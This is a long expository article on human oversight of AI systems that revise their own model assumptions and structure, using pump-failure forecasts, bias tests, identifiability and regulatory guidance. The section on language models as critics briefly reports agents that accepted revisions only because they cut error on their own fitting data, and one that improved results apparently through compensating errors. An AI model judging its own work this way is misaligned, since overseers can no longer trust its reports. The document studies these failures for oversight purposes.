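# Human oversight of AI systems that revise their own assumptions and model structure

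## What a model assumes and what a system can change in it

Many AI systems make their estimates and decisions with a model, a simplified representation that turns inputs into outputs. The model may be a tool the system uses, such as a forecasting program, or part of the system itself. People chose what went into the model, and some of their choices were guesses. Some systems can revise those choices by re-estimating the numbers, adding or dropping variables, rewriting the equations or editing their own code. Human oversight of such systems consists of the arrangements people use to understand, limit, approve, stop and undo these changes.

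The subject raises two questions. The first is whether a learning system can find systematic bias, an error in the same direction from case to case, in the values it started with. The second is what people should require of a system when it changes the structure of its model as well as the numbers in it.

### A pump model and four changes to it

Suppose a water company wants to forecast pump failures and has few records of its own. It takes a failure rate of 2% a year for a new pump from the manufacturer's handbook, and assumes that the rate climbs in a straight line with age:

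failure rate = r × (1 + b × age)

Here r is 2% a year and b is 0.1, so a ten-year-old pump has a failure rate of 4% and a twenty-year-old pump 6%.

The structure of this model consists of the variables it contains (only age), how they connect, and the form of the equation. The parameters are the numbers inside that structure, r and b. The handbook's 2% is a default value, the value a parameter has before anyone uses local data. Whyte (2021), in *Model structures and structural identifiability*, describes a structure as a collection of related models, in which each set of parameter values gives one fully specified model. Changing the equation, unlike changing r or b, therefore changes the structure.

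Suppose the company's repair log shows that pumps of every age fail 50% more often than forecast. Raising r to 3% corrects this by increasing every forecast by half, but the order of the pumps from most to least likely to fail stays the same. The company would change its repair budget but still replace the pumps in the same order. The same limit applies to *logistic recalibration*, in which medical statisticians fit a new intercept and slope to the output of an existing risk model. *A multiple-model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that this cannot improve the model's ability to rank high-risk patients above low-risk ones, because each patient's relative position stays the same.

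The log might instead show that new pumps fail as often as forecast but old ones fail more often. The company then raises b, the coefficient for age, to 0.2, which keeps the forecast for new pumps at 2% and raises it to 6% for ten-year-old pumps. Changing r or b is recalibration, which changes parameter values but not the model's structure.

A third possibility is that pumps in corrosive water fail early. No choice of r and b can express this, because the equation gives two pumps of the same age the same forecast. The company has to add a variable, equal to 1 in corrosive water and 0 elsewhere:

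failure rate = r × (1 + b × age) × (1 + c × water)

With c at 2, corrosive water triples the rate. Adding this variable is a structural revision, which means adding, removing or reconnecting variables, or changing the form of equations or code. It also changes what r means, which is easy to miss. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) splits a model into structural assumptions and parameters, and notes that the meaning of the parameters is specific to the structure. In the old equation, r was the failure rate of a new pump. In the new one, it is the failure rate of a new pump in clean water. If half the pumps of every age stand in corrosive water, r has to fall to 1% to keep the fleet average unchanged. A system that adds the variable but keeps the handbook's 2% will forecast twice as many failures as before.

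The last change is to the objective, and the equation stays the same. The company has been trying to prevent as many failures as possible, and now it decides to minimise the cost of stoppages. Pump A has a failure rate of 6% and a stoppage there costs $10,000, so the expected loss is $600 a year. Pump B has a failure rate of 3%, but a stoppage there costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $3,000 a year. The crew would have gone to A under the old objective but goes to B under the new one. A new objective can also change the model's parameter values, even when the records are the same, because fitting, as Whyte describes it, is a search for the values that optimise some objective function.

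| Change | New pump | Ten-year-old pump | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2% | 4% | |
| New rate, r = 3% | 3% | 6% | Recalibration |
| New age coefficient, b = 0.2 | 2% | 6% | Recalibration |
| New variable, with r = 1% and c = 2 | 1% in clean water, 3% in corrosive | 2% in clean water, 6% in corrosive | Structural revision |
| New objective | 2% | 4% | Same forecasts, different priorities |

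*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* applies much the same sequence to a real clinical model, M4, which estimates how an early pregnancy of unknown location will turn out. The paper measures performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. On patients from a later period, the original model scored 0.172. A new intercept brought this to 0.165, full recalibration to 0.158, and refitting all the coefficients to 0.157. A change in functional form gave 0.153, and adding a variable, the hormone progesterone, gave 0.150. New parameter values alone therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement, and for more than four-fifths on patients from other places. This is only one model, and the split could be quite different where an important variable is missing.

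The medical literature uses some of these terms differently. In *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, "model revision" means re-estimating some or all of the coefficients, which is recalibration as defined above. Adding a predictor is called "model extension", which is a structural revision.

### The systems concerned

The simplest case is a model that recalibrates on new data, such as a pump model that automatically re-estimates r from the repair log every month. *Guideline E-23*, which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from May 2027, lists this kind of "autonomous re-parametrization" among the difficulties that AI brings to model monitoring.

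Hospitals that refit their clinical risk models do so on a slower cycle, usually with statisticians in charge. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy tested performed better than leaving the model unchanged. Refitting more of the model did no better than simple recalibration, and often needed substantially more data to do as well.

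Language-model agents can change much more. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including program code, and an agent is software that lets such a network act in steps by running the code, reading the result and trying again. Given the repair log, an agent can write the pump equation, test it, add water quality and write the next version, even if nobody had listed water quality as an option. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) rightly objects that the architecture of today's large networks is rigid. A huge network facing a problem that suits a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) "does not become a decision tree". But an agent can write a decision tree and use it, which has much the same effect for the water company.

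Finally, there are agents that edit their own code. Here the revision can reach the procedure by which the agent tests and accepts revisions.

### Why the line between values and structure is useful but not sharp

Modellers in several fields distinguish errors in a model's parameters from errors in its structure because the two call for different remedies. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) separates parametric uncertainty, which comes from inaccurate input data, from structural uncertainty, which comes from the equations' limited ability to represent the real world. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) gives an example of structural uncertainty. At the time, DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, had no term for the methane that thawing permafrost releases as the planet warms, and better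 estimates of its existing parameters would not have added that feedback to the equations.

Structural changes also need stronger evidence, because a search over structures can find patterns in noise. Draper recounts a simulation by Adams, who tried 114 strategies for building regression models on data in which the outcome had no relation to any predictor. The average p-value (the probability of a fit at least that good by chance) should have been 0.5, but it was below 0.01 for every strategy that used one of two standard methods for selecting variables. Analysts who treat the selected structure as known will report error bars that are too narrow.

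Still, the line between changing a value and changing the structure depends on how the model is written. If c is zero in the longer pump equation, the water term vanishes and leaves the original model, so adding water quality amounts to changing the value of c. DeGennaro, Urban and colleagues (2018) build a method on this idea in *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators*. They write the equations of a physical system as a weighted sum of candidate terms, which turns uncertainty about structure into uncertainty about the weights, for which statisticians have far better tools. The list of terms can become long. By their formula, a system with three quantities tracked at nine neighbouring points has 406 candidate terms in each equation, and they rely on prior knowledge of the physics to shorten such lists. The method also cannot find a term that nobody put on the list.

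This matters for oversight because a developer could list forty candidate variables, set all their coefficients to zero, and describe each later addition as recalibration. It is more sensible to count any change in a coefficient to or from zero as a structural revision, because the change effectively adds or removes a variable.

Counting how many numbers changed is no safer. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows that one fixed equation with a single adjustable parameter, α, can reproduce any dataset to any chosen accuracy:

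f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) × arcsin √α)

The constant τ sets the accuracy. With suitable values of α, the same equation can reproduce drawings of animals, a voice recording and small colour pictures. The data are stored in the digits of α. A thousand data points at eight bits each need about 2,400 decimal digits. The equation doesn't learn from the data or predict anything beyond it, so nobody would use it in practice. But it shows that restricting a change to one parameter does not limit how much a model's output can change.

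Neural networks raise the same difficulty in systems that people do use. A designer fixes the architecture (the layers and their connections), and training then adjusts only the weights, which are parameters. Yet the network can switch to a different kind of method during training. Researchers often study this with modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the network first memorised its training examples. Its error on them dropped quickly to zero, while its accuracy on unseen sums fell from 5% to zero. It needed further training to reach a solution that worked on unseen sums. This delayed shift is known as grokking.

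*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a way to tell whether a network is using a general method or memorised answers at a given point in training. The general method relies on a few wave frequencies, whereas memorised answers should be spread across many. Deleting those few frequencies should therefore severely impair the general method but barely affect memorised answers, so a large drop in performance indicates that the network is using the general method.

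Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for modular addition, with sharp transitions between them as the researchers varied the network's width and its use of attention, the mechanism that lets one part of an input affect another. Those changes are partly architectural, so they are weaker evidence about weights alone. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of that work that both algorithms can exist in one network. It also claims, as its title indicates, that a single abstract algorithm underlies both, so whether two networks hold "different" internal models may depend on the level of detail at which they are compared. In any case, a reviewer learns rather little from a log entry reading "weights updated, architecture unchanged".

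### Oversight, validation and audit

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) narrows the loose term "human oversight" by separating it from control. Control covers operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, while oversight works after the event or at the level of policy. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, uses "human oversight" for both. It requires that the people in charge of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The broad sense is more useful for systems that revise themselves, because approving a change beforehand and undoing it later are parts of the same job.

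Under Article 14, the provider, which supplies the system, shares responsibility for oversight with the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to take. In the pump case, the provider is a software firm, the deployer is the water company, and the person who can stop the system is probably a maintenance manager. Manheim and Homewood warn that such a person may be there only as a formality, and that overseers need to understand a system's components and how it responds to change. A structural revision makes this harder, because what the manager learned about the old model may not hold for the new one.

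Validation is narrower. Specialist reviewers, independent of the developer, assess whether a model is sound and fit for its use, normally before it is first used. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a non-binding document issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get things changed. OSFI defines the roles of owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, and wants review to be independent of development. The US regulators put more weight on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure. They also extend validation to products that banks buy, including parameter values, and acknowledge that the seller may withhold the underlying data. The handbook's 2% would be a default value of this sort.

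Audit comes later and examines the process. According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors generally evaluate whether the practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeating the validators' work. For example, a validator would test the water-quality term on pumps that the developer had not used, and an auditor, perhaps a year later, would check that this test took place before the new equation went live and that it could have caught a bad equation.

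The regulator's definition of a model determines which systems get this treatment. OSFI kept its definition broad after firms asked for a narrower one, and it expressly includes AI methods. The US guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast, and banks are expected to set controls for them under their own governance practices. So if a language-model agent writes a statistical risk model for an American bank, the guidance covers the risk model but not the agent that wrote it and may rewrite it.

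## How a learning system detects a biased default value

The handbook's 2% failure rate is an assumption about other operators' pumps, and default values often come from sources like this. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Learning Optimizes Data-Driven Representation of Soil Organic Carbon* that Earth-system modellers mostly set parameters ad hoc, from field experiments, other models or the literature, and have rarely tested whether the values represent the real system.

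To test a default value, a system uses it to make forecasts, compares them with the outcomes, and checks whether the forecasts are mostly too high or mostly too low. If they are, it looks for the conditions under which this happens. Statisticians have worked this way for decades. A learning system can check far more parameters and groupings than a person could, but it faces the same limits on what it can learn from the data.

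### Testing whether the errors share a direction

A residual is the difference between an outcome and its forecast. One pump's residual is almost worthless as evidence, because the pump either fails or keeps running, and a forecast of 2% allows for both. The sum over many pumps is more useful. Let pᵢ be the forecast for one pump in one year, E the sum of all these forecasts, and O the number of failures that occurred. Then

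z = (O − E) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

The denominator is the standard deviation of the failure count when the forecasts are right. In that case, z falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 about 5% of the time by chance, so a value outside that range is evidence of bias. The formula assumes that pumps fail independently. If one night of frost breaks thirty pumps, z can be large even though the default is correct.

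Two errors can also cancel out in a total. Suppose the company has 6,600 pump-years of records, half from clean water and half from corrosive water, and the default predicts 66 failures in each half. The log contains 46 failures in clean water and 86 in corrosive water. The total is 132, as predicted, so z is zero, but testing the halves separately gives z-values of about −2.5 and +2.5. Two tests are more likely than one to produce a false alarm, so the system should halve the significance level for each (the Bonferroni correction). This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.24, which both z-values still exceed in magnitude.

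WIFA-UQ's *Model Bias in Wake Modeling*, the documentation of a software tool, defines a wind-farm model's bias as modelled power minus reference power, divided by the turbine's rated power so that farms are comparable. According to the documentation, models often underpredict the power that turbines lose in the disturbed air behind other turbines when the atmosphere is stable, and may overpredict it when the atmosphere is convective. At a farm that often has both conditions, these errors could cancel out and leave little average bias, even if forecasts were poor on most days.

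### How much data the pump company needs

Suppose the true failure rate of new pumps is 2.5%, so the default is too low by a fifth. The company wants a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the error. With p₀ as the default and p₁ as the true rate, the usual approximation for the number of pump-years is

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

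With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.025, this gives

n = (0.2744 + 0.1311)² / 0.005² ≈ 6,600

At that size, the default predicts 132 failures, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the test raises an alarm at 155 or more. The true rate produces 165 failures on average, and the count reaches the alarm threshold about four times in five. A company that always has 1,000 new pumps in service would need more than six and a half years of records to reach that sample size.

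The amount of data needed depends heavily on the size of the error. Detecting a true rate of 3% takes only about 1,750 pump-years, but detecting a rate of 2.2% takes almost 40,000. The amount also depends on how common failures are. For ten-year-old pumps, which have a default rate of 4%, detecting a true rate of 5% takes about 3,200 pump-years. The default predicts roughly 130 failures both here and in the original case, so the expected number of failures is a better guide to the strength of the test than the number of pumps. Defaults for very rare events are therefore hard to check, even in a large fleet.

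It makes sense to decide beforehand how large an error would matter. Morgan, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting bias due to input modelling in computer simulation*, build their test around this choice. The user names the smallest bias of practical relevance, and the test has a controlled probability of finding a bias at least that large. Their subject is a different bias, one that arises even when nobody has chosen a bad default. If a model's output is a curved function of its parameters, random errors in the parameters do not average out in the output. For a single parameter, their approximation is

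bias ≈ ½ × (variance of the parameter estimate) × (curvature of the output)

The average time between failures is 1/r, which is 50 years at a rate of 2%. If the company estimates r from about ten failures, the times it calculates with this formula will be about five years too long on average, even if its estimates of r are right on average. A system that finds an output consistently too high or too low therefore cannot immediately attribute the error to the default. Morgan and colleagues add that modellers had largely ignored the bias introduced by the formula because its square shrinks faster than the variance as data accumulate.

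### When the default comes with a stated uncertainty

Many models hold a default as a probability distribution, called a prior, that expresses how sure people were before they saw local data. The statistician George Box proposed in 1980 to check a model by asking how surprising the data are under everything the model assumed, including the prior. If π(r) is the prior and f(y | r) the probability of data y at failure rate r, the model predicts y with probability

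m(y) = ∫ f(y | r) π(r) dr

The p-value is the probability of drawing data at least as improbable, by this measure, as the data observed. In 2006 Evans and Moshonov adapted Box's calculation to check the prior alone. They first test whether the form of the model suits the data, then apply the calculation only to the smallest summary of the data that retains all the information about the parameter, which in the pump case is the number of failures. Odd features of the log that are unrelated to r therefore cannot count against the prior.

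Suppose the company's engineers believed that the failure rate was most likely near 2% and almost certainly between 1.5% and 2.6%. This belief roughly corresponds to a prior equivalent to 2,500 pump-years of experience. Over 6,600 pump-years, that prior predicts 132 failures with a standard deviation of about 22, twice that for a fixed rate of 2%. If the log contains 165 failures, the fixed default fails the test with a z of 2.9, but the prior passes because 165 is only 1.5 standard deviations from its prediction.

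More data at the same rate would not produce a conflict either, because 2.5% is within the range the engineers allowed. The data raise the estimate, to about 2.4% at this point. The check therefore finds only defaults that were both wrong and overconfident. A developer can avoid any conflict by declaring a very wide prior, so a reviewer should check the prior's width as well as its centre.

### Pooling sites and watching for change

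A small company with 330 pump-years of records expects 6.6 failures under the default rate and about 8 under the true rate, so it has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the error. If twenty such companies add up their O and E before calculating z, they have the full 6,600 pump-years and an 80% chance of detecting it.

Pooling helps with the correction too. A common method gives each site a compromise between its own record and the pooled rate:

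site rate = (w × pooled rate + site's failures) / (w + site's pump-years)

The weight w is large when sites resemble one another and small when they differ. With w at 2,500 and a pooled rate of 2.5%, a company with 12 failures in 330 pump-years would get an estimate of 2.6% instead of the 3.6% in its own log.

A default can also start out right and become wrong, for example when a supplier changes a seal. Drift detectors look for such changes. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

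Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + failures in month t − k)

For 1,000 new pumps, the default predicts 1.67 failures a month, while a rate of 2.5% would give 2.08. The standard k for telling these apart is 1.87. The total tends to fall back to zero while the default holds and to climb once the rate has risen. With an alarm level of 15, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 50 years and a delay of four to five years before the detector signals the new rate. A lower alarm level shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. Repeating the z-test every month would also raise many false alarms, and the same problem arises when a system tests one proposed update after another.

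### Studies that compared learned values with defaults

Tao and colleagues tested the default parameters of CLM5, a widely used model of the land surface, against measurements of carbon in 25,444 soil profiles across the contiguous United States. They estimated new values in several ways, including fitting a single set to all the profiles together and fitting a separate set at each site. They then trained a neural network to predict the site values from 60 local variables, such as climate and land cover, and ran CLM5 with the network's predictions.

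| Parameter values used in CLM5 | Variation explained (R²) | Root-mean-square error (kg of carbon per m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.32 | 15.9 |
| Drawn at random from the site values | 0.36 | 12.4 |
| One set fitted to all profiles | 0.43 | 11.4 |
| Predicted by the neural network | 0.62 | 9.0 |
| Separate set for each site | 0.95 | 3.3 |

With its default parameters, CLM5 overestimated soil carbon on the east and west coasts and underestimated it in the Midwest. It estimated 158 billion tonnes of carbon in the top 30 cm of soil across the whole region, while two independent soil maps gave 98 and 102 billion. With the network's parameters, its estimate was 101 billion.

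The single fitted set is the fairest comparison with the default, because both use the same values everywhere. Its error was more than a quarter lower, but regional biases remained, and only values that varied with local conditions largely removed them. The 0.95 is weak evidence about the default, because the model had its own parameters at each site and the team scored it on the profile it had just fitted. The network's 0.62 probably overstates its accuracy too, because the accompanying comparison covers only the sites used in training, although the team had set aside 20% of the site results for testing. Some parameters also stayed poorly constrained after fitting, and the network usually could not predict these well. We cannot tell from the study whether the default was biased for these parameters.

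Tsai, Feng and colleagues (2021) ran a stronger check in *From calibration to parameter learning*. They trained a network to choose parameters for VIC, a model of water moving between land and atmosphere, so that VIC matched satellite measurements of soil moisture. They then compared the results with those of an established default set, NLDAS-2, on evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air. Evapotranspiration was not used in the training, and the data for it came from a different satellite instrument.

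Their score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The defaults scored 0.44 and the network's parameters 0.55. A traditional algorithm that calibrated each location separately scored 0.38, worse than the defaults, even though it had matched soil moisture about as well as the network. If the team had looked only at soil moisture, the traditional calibration would have seemed successful. Tsai and colleagues credit the network's advantage to learning one rule for all locations, which made it less likely to fit noise at any one of them. With the sparsest training data, however, the network matched soil moisture less well than the traditional algorithm.

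The true parameter values were unknown in both studies. Droppers, Bierkens and Wanders (2026), in *Uncertainties in differentiable parameter learning calibration*, avoided this problem by generating artificial data from a global water model whose parameters they had set. The learning method was robust to gaps in geographical coverage and to different relationships between landscape and parameters. It was most sensitive to errors in the observations and in the neural network that replaced the water model during training. The learned parameters improved the simulation even when they were wrong. A learned value that performs better than the default is good evidence that the default was a poor choice for that model and dataset, but much weaker evidence that the learned value is correct.

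### Bounding a bias that nobody has modelled

The methods described so far test a value that somebody has written down. Particle physicists also worry about errors in their detectors that nobody has thought to include. *The DL Advocate* (Golutvin, Iniukhin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to calculate how large such an error could be.

The researchers begin with a measurement that disagrees with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. They assume the theory is right, rather than crediting new physics, and search for a detector fault that could have produced the result. They represent the fault as a weight for each particle collision, equal to 1 where physicists have correctly estimated the detector's chance of recording the event. They then look for weights that shift the disputed measurement while keeping certain control measurements, whose correct values are already known,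 within their allowed ranges.

They applied this to P₅′, a quantity that describes the angles at which particles leave a certain decay. An experiment at CERN had measured it 30–40% above the theoretical prediction. Without a control measurement, the search found a fault that could shift P₅′ by 0.24, or about 34% of the predicted value, enough to explain the anomaly. But the same fault would have shifted a closely related control measurement by about 0.15, a hundred times that measurement's uncertainty. When the search was limited to faults consistent with the control, the largest shift in P₅′ it could find was about 0.01.

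The result comes from a fast, simplified simulation, and the physicists chose the general form of the fault in advance, so a fault of another form could have a larger effect. The method also needs a control that resembles the disputed case. In a second example, a hypothetical decay, the controls left almost no room for a hidden bias when the signal particle was about as heavy as the control particles or heavier, but the possible bias grew as the signal particle became lighter. A water company could create a similar control by having staff count every failure by hand on a few hundred pumps. Any theory that the ordinary log misses a third of failures would then have to fit the hand counts too.

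Ordinary checks can miss important errors. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes small changes to the inputs of neural-network classifiers that stay within the detectors' known measurement errors. The changes leave the distribution of each input and the correlations between inputs statistically the same, but shift performance on the order of a percent. The paper concludes that conventional validation does not capture this sensitivity.

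### Language models as critics

Somebody has to decide which errors to look for, and the pump company would miss the effect of corrosive water if nobody thought of splitting the log that way. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, gave this job to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. It read the code of a statistical model and a description of the dataset, but not the data, and wrote short programs that each calculated one number likely to expose a weakness. Ordinary software then calculated the same number, T, on the real data and on many datasets simulated from the model:

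p = (simulated datasets with T at least as large as in the real data) / (all simulated datasets)

The software applied a Bonferroni correction and kept only the significant results, which limited the language model's ability to invent problems.

In one test, Li and colleagues created data in which a house's radon level depended on uranium in the ground and the floor where it was measured. They left the floor out of the model and added two irrelevant variables to the dataset. Of CriticAL's twenty criticisms, five passed the significance test, and four of these correctly pointed to the floor. A language model that criticised the predictions directly, without a statistical test, prompted revisions that often added every available variable. On artificial datasets where the model was correct, CriticAL's false alarm rate closely matched the chosen significance level.

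The team also applied CriticAL to real datasets with models written by experts. A second language model revised each model in response to the criticisms, and the best revision beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of datasets. Picking the best of several attempts raises that figure. A more informative comparison is with a critic that saw only the model's code and no results from the data. CriticAL did better by more than two standard errors on 53% of datasets and the code-only critic on 29%, so testing against data helped, though the code alone was often enough to suggest an improvement.

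CriticAL can miss a biased default because, in these experiments, it simulated from models that had already learned from the same data. If learning has already moved the pump model's rate from 2% to nearly 2.5%, its simulations will match the log and won't show that the default was too low. To test the default, the system has to simulate with the original value or prior, as Box's check does.

Later systems have put such critics inside automated research loops. *auto-psych* (2026), which automates psychology research, uses CriticAL's method. Its prompt instructs the critic to choose its statistics before seeing any results, so that it does not search for a low p-value, and not to propose a new model itself. These rules are sensible, but enforcing them in the surrounding software would be safer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) includes a looser design as a baseline, in which the critic inspects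 plots of predictions against data and describes the discrepancies in words.

Recent agents still tend to judge their own models poorly. *Unsatz* (2026) had nine language models investigate 80 simulated systems and find their governing equations. The best solved 48. Agents that had correctly identified a system's hidden states or interactions still wrote inadequate equations, and they accepted revisions because the changes reduced error on the data already used for fitting. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) cites earlier work in which coding agents built physical models that left systematic residuals on the agents' own data, and in which an agent improved an urban land model's results by tuning it, apparently through compensating errors. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents make it easy to produce plausible positive findings. On this evidence, language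 models are useful for suggesting where a bias might be, but a fixed test on fresh data should decide whether it exists.

### Where detection fails

The most common problem is probably that the system sees outcomes for only some cases, which its own forecasts helped to choose. Suppose the company overhauls the 200 pumps with the highest forecasts each year. If an overhauled pump keeps running, the overhaul may have prevented a failure, or the forecast may have been too high. Nobody can tell which from the log, so an age coefficient that is far too large could go uncorrected indefinitely. Research teams can create the same problem when they clean their data. Tao and colleagues discarded soil profiles on which the fitted model did worse than a simple average, which are the profiles most likely to show that something other than the parameters was wrong.

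If every case has some known chance of escaping intervention, statisticians can correct for the selection by weighting each observed case by the inverse of that chance:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ (outcomeᵢ / chance of observing case i)

The sum runs over the observed cases, and N counts all cases. The method fails if some group has no chance of being observed, so the company would have to leave a few randomly chosen high-risk pumps alone. This is expensive and slow. If the company leaves 20 of the 200 pumps alone each year and their forecast failure rate is 6%, it would need about a century to detect a true rate of 7.5% with 80% power. Sharing data with other companies would help if they also left some pumps alone.

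Forecasts can also change the outcomes themselves, which Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020. Suppose pumps without extra maintenance fail at 4% a year, and the company does more maintenance when the forecast is higher, so that

observed rate = 4% × (1 − 25 × forecast)

A forecast of 2% leads to enough maintenance to halve the failures, so the observed rate is also 2%. The default appears perfect, although it is only half the rate that the company would face if it stopped the extra maintenance. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, as this default is. Refitting does not necessarily lead to the stable value. If the forecast starts at 3%, the observed rate is 1%. Refitting the forecast to 1% then produces an observed rate of 3%, and the forecast alternates between the two values indefinitely. Perdomo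 and colleagues proved that repeated refitting does converge if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

A third difficulty arises when the measurements share the model's bias. The test compares the model with a record of reality, so what it measures is

apparent bias = model's bias − record's bias

If the handbook and the repair log both count only failures that stop a pump, they both omit slow leaks, and the difference between them is zero. WIFA-UQ accepts high-resolution simulations as a reference for wind models, alongside operating data and measurements. Such a simulation may be far more detailed than the model under test, but it is also a model and could share the same assumptions. The independent satellite instrument that Tsai and colleagues used partly addresses this problem. They caution that its evapotranspiration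 figures come from separate observations but are not the truth.

Finally, someone may have deliberately set the default cautiously. A fleet of 1,000 new pumps with a true failure rate of 2% has 20 failures in an average year. If running out of spares costs nine times as much as holding one too many, the company should stock enough for nine years in ten, which is 26 spares. A system that treats 26 as a forecast of failures will find a consistent upward bias of 30%, and if it lowers the number to 20, the company will run short in more than four years out of ten. The system can't tell from the residuals that the margin was deliberate. The company has to record whether each default is meant as a best estimate or a safe value, and safe values should be tested by whether they cover the intended share of cases.

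### What a detected bias establishes

A statistically significant result on well-chosen data shows that, under the conditions tested, forecasts made with the default value err in one direction by more than chance would explain. It doesn't show whether the value or the model's structure causes the error, because a missing variable can also push the residuals in one direction.

An alarm also doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of the size of the error, especially when data are scarce. With 2,000 pump-years, the default predicts 40 failures, and the test detects that the default is too low only if there are at least 53, a rate of 2.65%. If the true rate is 2.5%, the observed rate in every log that triggers this alarm is therefore too high, and a system that immediately adopts it will replace a default that was too low with one that is too high. The system should re-estimate the rate on new data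 or move the default only part of the way toward the observed rate.

A failure to find bias often means even less. The small company with 330 pump-years will miss the error about seven times in eight, so finding no bias gives it little reason to trust the handbook. That result is informative only when the company also states how large an error the test could have found.

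## Telling a wrong parameter from a wrong structure

Suppose every pump in the repair log stands in corrosive water, and new pumps there fail at 6% a year, although the handbook gives 2%. The handbook may be wrong, in which case r should be 6%. Or the handbook may be right for clean water and corrosion may triple the rate, in which case r should stay at 2% and the model needs the water term, with c equal to 2. Both versions forecast 6% for every new pump in the log, so ten more years of records from the same pumps would fit both equally well. Their forecasts differ only for pumps in clean water, where the first gives 6% and the second 2%.

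This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether data can, in principle, single out one explanation or parameter value from the others. The data in the log determine the product r × (1 + c), but not r or c separately. In this example, someone has thought of water quality, but often nobody knows what the model lacks. Statisticians then need a way to represent an error without naming its cause.

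### The Kennedy–O'Hagan model

The standard way comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They were concerned with simulators, which are complex models written as computer programs, and described each measurement of the real system as a sum:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the measurement, such as a pump's age, and θ for the unknown parameters, which are the same for every measurement. The first term is the simulator's output for those conditions and parameters. The discrepancy is the gap between reality and the simulator that remains even with the right θ. It can change with x, but repeating a measurement under the same conditions does not change it. The noise differs from one measurement to the next and averages out.

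Repeating a measurement therefore separates the noise from the rest. The average of many measurements at one x approaches simulator plus discrepancy, but nothing in the equation says how to divide that sum. For any θ at all, there is a discrepancy that makes the fit perfect:

discrepancy(x) = reality(x) − simulator(x, θ)

Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown curve and give it a prior called a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over curves, usually centred on zero, in which neighbouring points tend to have similar values. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives as the main reasons for this choice that the curves can be smooth and that the method takes relatively little computation. These are good reasons, but neither is evidence that a particular simulator's errors are centred on zero.

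Analysts can also leave the discrepancy out. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (Schenk and Romero, 2026) sorts calibrations into eight types, half of which have no discrepancy term. In those, a structural error can only end up in θ or in the noise. A reviewer should find out which type a system used before interpreting the parameters it reports.

### A machine with friction

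Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with a deliberately simple example. A machine turns effort x into work. Without losses it would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises:

actual work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The model leaves out friction and has one parameter, the machine's efficiency:

modelled work = θx

Suppose a system starts with a default of 0.65 for θ, which is correct, and receives 11 measurements at evenly spaced efforts from 0.2 to 4. The default's forecasts are too high at every point, by 1% at the lowest effort and 20% at the highest, so with precise measurements a test for bias would rightly raise an alarm. The system then fits θ by least squares. For this model the formula is

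θ = Σ(effort × work) / Σ(effort²)

Without noise, the result is 0.563. The root-mean-square error on the 11 points falls from 0.217 to 0.049, but the system has replaced a correct value with a wrong one.

| Effort | Actual work | Forecast with θ = 0.65 (default) | Forecast with θ = 0.563 (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.130 (1% high) | 0.113 (13% low) |
| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 (10% high) | 1.125 (5% low) |
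| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 (20% high) | 2.250 (4% high) |
| 10 | 4.333 | 6.500 (50% high) | 5.626 (30% high) |

The fitted value gives better forecasts than the default over most of the range, and even at an effort of 10, far outside the data. The default is better only below an effort of about 1.4, where friction has little effect. So a parameter can be wrong even when it improves the fit, and the fit alone does not reveal the error. An engineer who reads θ as the machine's efficiency would conclude that the efficiency is 13% below specification, and might replace a working part.

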